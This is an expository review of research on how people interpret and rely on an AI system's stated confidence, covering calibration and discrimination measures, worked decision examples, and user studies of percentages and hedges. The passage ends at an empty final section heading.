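# How people weigh an AI system's expressed confidence when deciding whether to rely on it

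## What a statement of confidence is worth to someone deciding whether to rely on it

Expressed confidence is any indication an AI system gives of how likely it is to be right. A chatbot may open its answer with "I'm not sure, but". A medical imaging tool may print 87% beside a diagnosis, and a coding assistant may say it can build a feature before writing any code. The user then has to decide whether to rely on the system, either by acting on its answer or by handing it the task.

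Reliance means acting on an AI's answer or giving it a task. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so a doctor may doubt a tool and still follow it at the end of a long shift. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for physicians and describes reliance as appropriate when it matches the accuracy of the advice. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

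Even an AI with a good record gets some answers wrong, so users who rely on it to the same degree every time will either accept some wrong answers or reject some right ones. To avoid both errors, they need something that varies from answer to answer, as expressed confidence can. Its value depends on how much more often the AI expresses high confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Scores, hedges and highlighted words

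A confidence score is a number or a bar, and developers can produce one in several ways. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can therefore serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Developers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether the answer will be right. These methods all estimate internal confidence, the probability of being right that one can read from the model itself, whether or not the user sees it.

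The other way to get a score is to prompt the model to include a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often withhold token probabilities from their customers, whereas anyone can ask any model for a number. But the model generates this number as text, in the same way as the rest of the answer, and it isn't guaranteed to match the token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers.

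A model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how somebody asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. If the formats measured one underlying quantity, they would rank the questions in roughly the same order. The rank correlations between them were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, but the models still passed on about a quarter of those questions. Under the scoring rule, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two thirds. These models are old and very small,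 so the size of the disagreement may not carry over to current products.

A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "it seems" or "I'm not sure, but". Models generate hedges the same way they generate other text. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether hedges match a model's internal confidence. They estimated how likely a reader would think each answer was to be true, judging only by its wording. Then they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the first. The GPT and Gemini models of the time almost never hedged unless prompted to, even when their repeated answers conflicted. When prompted, they produced some hedges, but these were only weakly related to the conflicts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and wording that ignores internal confidence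 scores 0.5, the best result was 0.70. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the experiment is better evidence that hedges can fail to match internal confidence than of how large the mismatch is today.

Highlighting can show users which part of a long answer is doubtful. An interface might colour or underline the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. However, a low probability can reflect a choice between equivalent words ("big" or "large") rather than doubt about a fact.

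Even a statement that perfectly matched a model's internal confidence would sometimes mislead, because internal confidence can itself be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, discuss factual errors that models make with high internal confidence. If a model gives the same false date on every attempt, there is no inconsistency for a statement of confidence to reflect. It makes no difference to the user whether the wording misrepresents the model's internal confidence or that confidence is misplaced. The user needs stated confidence to correspond to correct answers, and there are two quite different ways to measure whether it does.

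### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level. If an AI attaches 80% to a hundred answers and eighty of them are right, it is calibrated at 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. In the form that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use, with *N* answers in *B* bins and *n_b* answers in bin *b*:

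$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose an AI gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in five of them, and four of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other five, and two are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 20 points in the second. Because the groups are the same size, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

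Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers; the curve plots how many right answers and how many wrong ones a user would accept at each possible cut-off). It has a simpler reading. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random: the AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) sets out. Writing *S₊* for the confidence of a random right answer and *S₋* for that of a random wrong one:

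$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(S_+>S_-)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_+=S_-)$$

An AUC of 1 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The ten answers above include six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, and the scores tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

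Now let the AI attach 60% to all ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so its statements match its accuracy exactly and the ECE falls to zero. Every pair is a tie, and the AUC falls to 0.5. By the calibration measure the AI has improved, and yet its statements no longer help anybody tell a good answer from a bad one. (Yona, Geva and Matias use the same case, a constant 60%, to make the point.)

If the labels change from 90% and 60% to 99% and 95%, the ECE rises to 0.37, but the AUC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers is the same. This AI is badly overconfident, but a user with enough experience of it could learn that answers labelled 99% are right four times in five and those labelled 95% are right two times in five. The labels would then be as useful to that user as accurate ones. If the AI labels every answer 60%, even an experienced user can't use the labels to tell which answers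 are more likely to be right.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on earlier calibration measures, a forecaster who always states the average rate scores at least as well as one who honestly states the true probability of each event. Chance explains much of this. The honest forecaster states many different probabilities and has few cases at each, so luck alone can make the observed frequencies differ from the stated probabilities. Luck matters less for the constant forecaster because all the cases are grouped together.

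Real models come close to expressing the same confidence in every answer. When Ghosh and colleagues compared methods on 842 questions, the models' adjusted verbal labels had roughly half the calibration error of agreement between repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement did twice as well on a measure of how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall average. The verbal labels had low error because they stayed near that average. Training can push a model the same way. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a method that rewards calibrated scores. Its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUC did not rise. The model had moved its scores among a few frequently used values without learning which answers should get which score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested joint human and AI work and found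 that, on some datasets, the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong.

Yona and colleagues (2026) simulated a calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and calculated how many right answers it would lose by withholding low-confidence answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. The loss depends on the AUC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. At an AUC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 it has to withhold about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. A user who accepts only high-confidence answers loses the same share of right answers. Published AUCs for factual questions, mostly from older models such as GPT-4, cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

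### The standard experiment

Researchers mostly use variations on one procedure to study how people respond to an AI's expressed confidence. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) describes the setting, in which an AI offers a prediction or an explanation and a person makes the final decision. In the laboratory, participants answer a series of questions to which the researchers know the answers. Many studies have them answer alone first, then show them the AI's answer and ask for a final one, while others show the AI's answer from the start. The researchers vary what comes with the AI's answer, for instance by giving one group a confidence score and another group nothing.

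If participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can tell whether someone who agrees with the AI at the end changed her mind because of it or thought so all along. Only a change of mind is clear evidence of reliance. But people outside the laboratory rarely write down their own answer first, and doing so may make them more attached to that answer.

How often people agree with an AI is weak evidence of whether they use it well. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right and two users each accept 80 of its answers. One accepts the 80 right answers, while the other accepts 64 right and 16 wrong, as would be expected from picking at random. Better final answers are not enough evidence either, because, as Steyvers and Kumar note, anyone working with an AI more accurate than themselves can improve by always following it. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement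 separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Following a wrong answer counts as overreliance, and rejecting a right one counts as underreliance. A display that raises reliance in both cases has not helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Küper and colleagues ran the two-step version with 223 dermatologists, who classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers controlled when the advice was wrong. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched 139 times (10%). In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 487 times (86%). Someone who never changed an answer would score 100% on this second measure, so the 86% is weak evidence of good judgement. In both groups of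 cases, the dermatologists mostly kept their first opinion, and overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point with the AI's help. Across all the cases, they did rely slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice.

### One decision worked through

The experiments record whether people accept right and wrong answers. To say what a statement of confidence is worth, one also needs the costs. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, set out a simple model of them, in order to study an AI with an interest in being chosen, but the user's side of it applies to any AI. A finished task is worth *r*. Doing it oneself costs *e* in effort and always succeeds. Delegating costs a smaller amount *c*, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. Doing the task oneself leaves *r − e*. Delegating leaves *rp − c* on average, so it pays when

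$$p>1-\frac{e-c}{r}$$

Suppose a person values a finished task at 100, and loses 40 by doing it themselves or 15 by delegating it. Doing it themselves yields 60. Delegating yields 100*p* − 15 on average, where *p* is the chance of success, so delegating is better when *p* is above 75%.

The AI in this example succeeds at 70% of tasks, so with nothing else to go on the user should never delegate: always delegating yields 55. But suppose that before each task the AI either states that it is confident or does not, and that it makes the statement on 90% of the tasks it will complete and 60% of those it will fail. Over 100 tasks, the counts look like this:

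| | AI succeeds | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confident" | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| No such statement | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The AI completes 63 of the 81 tasks it labels "confident" (78%) and 7 of the other 19 (37%). The 75% threshold lies between these rates, so the user should delegate the tasks labeled "confident" and do the rest herself. The delegated tasks bring in 6,300 and cost 1,215 in fees, and the 19 she keeps bring in 1,140. Her net total is 6,225, or 62.25 per task.

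So the statement is worth 2.25 per task, the difference between 62.25 and the 60 she could get by ignoring the AI. That is a small gain for a statement that sounds informative. She would get 77.50 with an AI that declared confidence on all its successes and none of its failures.

If the AI states confidence equally often before successes and failures, the chance of success after "confident" is 70%, the same as with no statement, so the statement is worth nothing. It can also be worth nothing when it still favours successes. If the share of failures that come with "confident" rises from 60% to 70%, the AUC drops only from 0.65 to 0.60. But the chance of success after "confident" is then exactly 75%, the point at which the user is indifferent, so acting on the statement gains her nothing. Discrimination has practical value only when it can move the user's estimate of success across the threshold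 for her decision.

That threshold depends on her costs as well as on the AI. If doing the task herself cost 60 instead of 40, delegating would be worthwhile above a 55% chance of success, so she should delegate by default, for an average yield of 55. The original statement would then help her by showing, when it was missing, which tasks to keep. On the 19 tasks without it, the chance of success is 37%, so she would do those herself and raise her average to 58.45. Two people can therefore be right to use the same statement from the same AI in opposite ways. The example also leaves out verification, which means checking the answer against a source other than the AI's own text. A check that takes little effort can make delegating worthwhile at a lower chance of success.

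A user can treat an AI's stated confidence as evidence or as reassurance. She treats it as evidence when she changes her reliance in proportion to how well the statement distinguishes the AI's successes from its failures. She treats it as reassurance when it makes her feel safer or check less, regardless of how well it predicts that the AI is right. Suppose the AI comes to state confidence before 80% of its failures, so that it is right 72% of the time when it states confidence. A user who treats the statement as evidence stops delegating and still gets 60. A user who continues to delegate when the AI states confidence averages 57.75, and would be better off if the AI had stated nothing.

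### How well current models' statements track correctness

The best recent models state confidence that is informative, though models differ a great deal. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 four-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. The Gemini model got 82.7% of the questions right, and stating 82.7% every time would have scored 0.143, so its probabilities carried information about particular answers. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Forecasts about whole tasks can be much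 less accurate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%, for an ECE of 0.51. The AUC was nevertheless 0.71, as the model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and the model had picked the problems itself. Still, the percentages would have been fairly useful to a mathematician deciding which conjectures to try first, even though they greatly overstated the chance of success.

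In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. In the four models that answer without a reasoning stage, including GPT-4o, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted commitment but predicted correctness no better than chance. He interprets a high number as mainly a sign that the model will stand by its answer. The case is weaker for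 the four models that reason at length before answering. Their token probabilities at the end capture only part of their uncertainty, and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Across all eight models, the AUC of stated confidence for correctness was at most 0.77. Going by the simulation of Yona, Geva and Matias, a cautious user would still lose a large share of the right answers at that level.

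## What people take a percentage or a hedge to mean

A user who reads "85%" or "I'm fairly sure" has to judge from it how likely the answer is to be right. She has to work out whether it refers to the whole answer, part of it, or the source behind it. If the confidence is expressed in words, she also has to attach a rough probability to them. She then combines that with what she knows about the subject and with the rest of the text, including how long and how well argued it is. Even a statement of confidence that tracks correctness can stop being useful at any of these steps.

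### How likely is "likely"?

Psychologists have been asking people to put numbers on probability words since the 1960s. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of how laypeople read such words in health information. On average, people took "possible" to mean 43%, "likely" 72% and "very likely" 84%, but individual estimates ranged from 20% to 100% for "very likely" and from 0% to 80% for "rare". Official bodies also define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO.

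*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested how 94 people in the United States interpreted 14 expressions of uncertainty. They read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and rated how probable Sonia thought the event was, in steps of five percentage points. On average, the most common reply to an expression made up only 28% of replies, though the most common replies rose in a sensible order from the least certain expression to the most certain.

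*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several literature reviews found that a person tends to read a given probability word the same way each time, though other studies dispute this. If readers are consistent, differences in how they read a word damage calibration more than discrimination. Suppose one user reads an AI's "likely" as 60% and another reads it as 85%. If both should delegate only above 75%, they will act differently on the same word, and one of them will be wrong. But both can still tell that the AI's "likely" answers are more likely to be right than its "possible" ones.

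*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common. Scottish avalanche forecasts are an extreme case. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. A user who adjusts in this way might read "likely" about a rare disease as a lower probability than "possible" about a cold, and so misjudge which of the AI's answers is more probable. Publishing a table of definitions seems to help only a little. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which the European Food Safety Authority uses, cites experiments in which showing readers the climate panel's table only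 slightly reduced the mismatch between the intended probabilities and the ones readers understood.

A hedge in an AI's summary may also reflect the source's doubt rather than the model's. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable" and asked for headlines. The headline for the passage on human causes of climate change used "Conclude", while the one for the passage linking vaccines to autism used "Suggests Possible Link". When six of the better models put a number on how certain a speaker sounded, their estimates averaged 7 points lower if the speaker's claim was false. The difference was much smaller for human participants. So a user who asks an AI to summarise a paper may get a mixture of the scientists' doubt and the model's. In the vaccine case this arguably helps her, but she can't tell from the headline whose doubt she is reading.

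### What a percentage refers to

With a percentage, users don't have to attach a number to a word, but they still have to know what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects, some with "85%" or "30%" beneath the chatbot's replies. Some interviewees took the percentage as the probability that the reply was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

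These readings call for different actions. Suppose a reply makes 20 statements about a drug and carries a score of 85%. A user who takes the score as the chance that the whole reply is right will think it probably has no errors. If she takes it as the share of statements that are accurate, she should expect three false ones and try to find them before she takes the drug. If she takes it as the share that the source supports, she still doesn't know whether the source is right. If she thinks it means the AI has verified everything, she has no reason to check. Even if the developer had calibrated the score perfectly as the chance that the reply is right, a user with any of the other three readings would misuse it.

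Most of the eight young people interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Some found the percentages vague because nothing explained how the AI had arrived at them. The sample is large enough to show that these readings exist, but too small to show how common each one is. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a score means and what it is based on, which seems sensible, though they did not test whether it works.

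In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its health advice, and 59% said the same for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents checked its answers.

In one experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's reply about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The researchers varied the reply's correctness and its expressed confidence independently, so high-confidence replies were no more likely to be right. They showed confidence as a label, a percentage, a chat bubble, or wording alongside source icons. Other participants saw only source icons or no indicator. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), participants rated high-confidence replies 3.77 on average and low-confidence replies 3.62,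 a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The researchers did not detect a difference in this effect between displays. Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust.

Participants still rated low-confidence replies well above the midpoint of the accuracy scale, which is surprising if they took "30%" to mean that the reply was probably wrong. They may have paid little attention, as they had only a static picture and nothing to decide. The question may also have blurred the result, because it asked how accurate the reply was rather than how likely it was to be right. Participants also weren't good at spotting errors from the content. They rated wrong replies, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day, only 0.15 points below right ones.

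### What people believe after reading an answer

Many chatbot answers have no confidence score and few hedges, so users have to judge them by the text alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people do this and compared their beliefs with the models' internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers took internal confidence from token probabilities. The trivia questions had no answer letters, so the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

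Steyvers and colleagues had 301 participants each read 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimate the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. The models' own probabilities did so with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. Participants learned very little from the explanations of what the models' probabilities indicated about which answers were wrong. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do detectably better.

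The researchers also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's stated probabilities were further from the AI's actual accuracy than the AI's own were. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the AI. Part of the gap could come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get an even spread of the models' internal confidence, they included more hard questions than usual, and GPT-4o mini got only 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Participants who expected the AI to perform as it usually does would have looked overconfident. But this can't explain the result for PaLM2, which had the largest human calibration error even though it did about as well on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

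In the second experiment, which had 179 participants, the researchers prompted each model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so the phrase was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. People still read the hedges in the right order. They thought an answer less likely to be right after "not sure" than after "somewhat sure", and less likely after "somewhat sure" than after "sure". The evidence for both differences was statistically strong for all three models.

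When the researchers asked for an unsure explanation, however, the model added reasons for doubt as well as the phrase, and some of the reasons were bad. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together, but its short "not sure" explanation contained a spurious objection and gave a different option as correct. Only the versions with no explanation, which were about nine words long, isolate the effect of the phrase.

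Explanation length had its own effect on people's confidence in an answer, which was highest after long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), lower after short ones (24 to 34) and lowest after none. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. (Both are lower than in the first experiment, as one would expect when the phrases are unrelated to correctness.) Steyvers and colleagues infer that people were reading superficially and using length as a cue. They also suggest, but did not test, that training may make the problem worse. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so a model trained on human preferences may learn to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

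These models are old, and newer ones may write quite different explanations by default. The effects of phrasing and length depend partly on readers, so they seem more likely to hold for newer models than the exact size of the gaps.

### Matching the words to internal confidence

If people rank hedges correctly but the text doesn't reflect the model's internal confidence, an obvious remedy is to choose the phrase based on that confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation. They set two cut-offs for each model. For GPT-3.5, the right phrase was "not sure" when internal confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. They then went back to the second experiment and kept only the judgments where the participant had seen the right phrase. For example, they dropped a judgment if the participant had read "I am sure" on a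 question where GPT-3.5's internal confidence was 40%.

The table gives the AUC for each case, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets.

| Model | Internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.15) |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.29) | 0.65 (0.23) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.17) | 0.69 (0.11) |

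Matching closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. Some of the gap would probably remain even if readers interpreted the phrases perfectly, because three phrases convey less than a full range of probabilities. In another experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, which made the wording less formulaic. The same selection procedure then produced AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

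The table makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.65 and the ECE averaged 0.20 across all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than with the default explanations. A more basic limitation is that nobody in the study used a system whose phrases tracked its internal confidence. Participants saw "sure" and "not sure" attached to answers more or less at random. People who used a system with matching phrases for weeks might learn to give those phrases more weight, or they might stop noticing them, and we can't tell which from a simulation based on single judgments.

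### Why doubt alone does not improve the answer

On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the AI's. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 51% with GPT-3.5, which got 52% of the same questions right, and 45% with PaLM2, which got 47%. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases with matched phrases, participants' judgments of the AI improved but their own answers did not.

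This makes sense once one considers what a participant could do with her doubt. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's answer is right, and let *q* be the chance that she would pick the right one of the remaining options if the AI were wrong. Keeping the AI's answer succeeds with probability *p*. Switching succeeds only if the AI is wrong and she then picks correctly, so it pays when

$$(1-p)\,q>p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{q}{1+q}$$

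With four options and no knowledge of the subject, *q* is one third, so she should switch only if the AI's answer has less than a 25% chance of being right. If she learns that the chance is 40%, she knows the answer is probably wrong, but it is still her best option because each of the others has a 20% chance.

The participants who did switch knew a little more than this. On the questions where they departed from the AI's answer, the AI was right 39% of the time and they were right 33% of the time. The AI was wrong on the other 61%, so when it was wrong they found the right answer about 54% of the time, well above the one third expected from guessing. But with *q* at 54%, switching improves accuracy only when the AI has less than about a 35% chance of being right. The answers they rejected were less accurate than the AI's average, but they would still have done slightly better by keeping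 them.

Participants in the experiment had to answer every question and were told to use their own knowledge and the AI's response. Outside the laboratory, a user who doubts an answer can often postpone the decision, ask a colleague or check the answer elsewhere. To choose any of these options, she needs to know only that the answer is doubtful.

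## Deciding on an answer that comes with a confidence score

A user who sees a confidence score beside an AI's answer can follow that answer or keep her own. If she treats the score as evidence, she will follow the AI more often at 95% than at 60%. That doesn't guarantee better decisions, because her own answer may be less reliable than the AI's even when the score is 60%.

### Following high scores more than low ones

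The idea of showing a score with each answer comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "will not". A classifier usually computes a probability for each category, and developers can display the highest as a confidence score. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, noted that people accept more of a classifier's predictions when they learn that its overall accuracy is high, but that this may not help them tell its good predictions from its bad ones, whereas a score for each prediction might.

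They tested this with 72 people recruited online, who used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to guess whether somebody in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice rounds, participants made 40 guesses, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. They guessed alone first and then chose between their own prediction and the classifier's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of 10 the classifier was right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated, and the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

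Participants who saw scores chose the classifier's prediction more often when its confidence was high, especially above 80%, while those who saw no scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The effect was large, with the reported test statistic implying that it accounted for about 20% of the variation in switching that other factors left unexplained. The effect was similar for participants who had to choose without seeing the classifier's prediction. Nine other participants saw a chart instead of a score, showing how each fact had contributed to the prediction, and they did not follow high-confidence predictions more often.

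Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, obtained a weaker result with a much larger sample. Their 1,224 participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. Some saw a classifier's predictions with confidence scores that were all between 50% and 80%, while others saw the same predictions with scores that were all between 80% and 100%. The researchers also varied the classifier's claimed accuracy (60% or 90%) and its actual accuracy on the first 20 tasks (55% or 95%).

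Higher scores made participants believe the predictions were more likely to be right. Average belief rose by 7 percentage points, or 0.72 standard deviations, in the groups with the less accurate classifier, and by 0.47 standard deviations in the other groups. But participants who had first disagreed with the less accurate classifier switched to its answer only slightly more often when scores were high, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.31). In the paper's supplement, Rechkemmer and Yin report that the level of the scores accounted for 11% of the variation in belief and 0.5% of the variation in switching.

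These participants noticed the scores, since their beliefs changed, but the change was probably too small to affect many decisions. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the classifier is right and she is wrong has no reason to switch when her estimate rises to 37%. Distrust may also have played a part, because high scores raised belief more when the researchers said the classifier was 90% accurate than when they said it was 60% accurate. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025), a qualitative study, also found that trust and use of the confidence display differed between a better-calibrated classifier and a less well-calibrated one.

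The two experiments are more compatible than they look. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw the full range of scores from one classifier and could treat a 95% prediction differently from a 60% one. The later experiment compared people using a generally confident classifier with people using a generally unconfident one, and those in the low-score groups never saw a score above 80%. People can be good at using one AI's scores to rank its answers and still not follow a more confident AI more often.

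The difference between belief and behaviour also matters when reading other studies. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust, published between 2023 and mid-2025. In 24 of them, the researchers measured trust only by asking participants about it, which can't establish whether anyone followed the AI.

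### When high certainty is no more accurate than low certainty

One experiment separated the confidence score from the quality of a language model's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports the final version, and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier one. The 208 participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, they saw a verdict with a certainty score and could open two documents on which the model, the mid-sized open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had based its verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, so participants who doubted the model did not have to guess.

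The researchers chose eight claims, four on which the model's certainty was high (above 50%) and four on which it was low. They picked them so that the model was right on half of each group, which made the score useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants nevertheless used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. They were also more confident in their own decisions when certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6).

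Participants still distinguished right advice from wrong, relying on 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The documents probably helped them most, since participants named these as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the certainty score for 31%. The score may have influenced some people without their realising it, but the claims themselves could also explain part of the difference in reliance between high- and low-certainty verdicts. Each claim had the same score for every participant, so the comparison is between four high-certainty claims and four different low-certainty ones. One of the high-certainty claims was that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas, and many people would have accepted the verdict of "false" whatever the score.

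It is also puzzling that people used almost half of the low-certainty verdicts. The instructions explained that certainty indicated how confident the system was that its verdict was correct, and gave 1% as an example of very low confidence. Taken literally, a verdict of "false" with 31% certainty is more likely to be wrong than right. People may have judged those verdicts from the documents, or they may have read the scores only as relatively high or low. The experiment can't show whether scores improve decisions, because every participant saw them.

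A score's effect on users' confidence in their own judgment may also depend on whether it is compared with a different score or with no score. *Show me the evidence* and the thesis compare high scores with low ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a single uncertainty score per answer with no uncertainty information, and found that the score reduced users' confidence in their own final answers.

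### Why decisions may not improve

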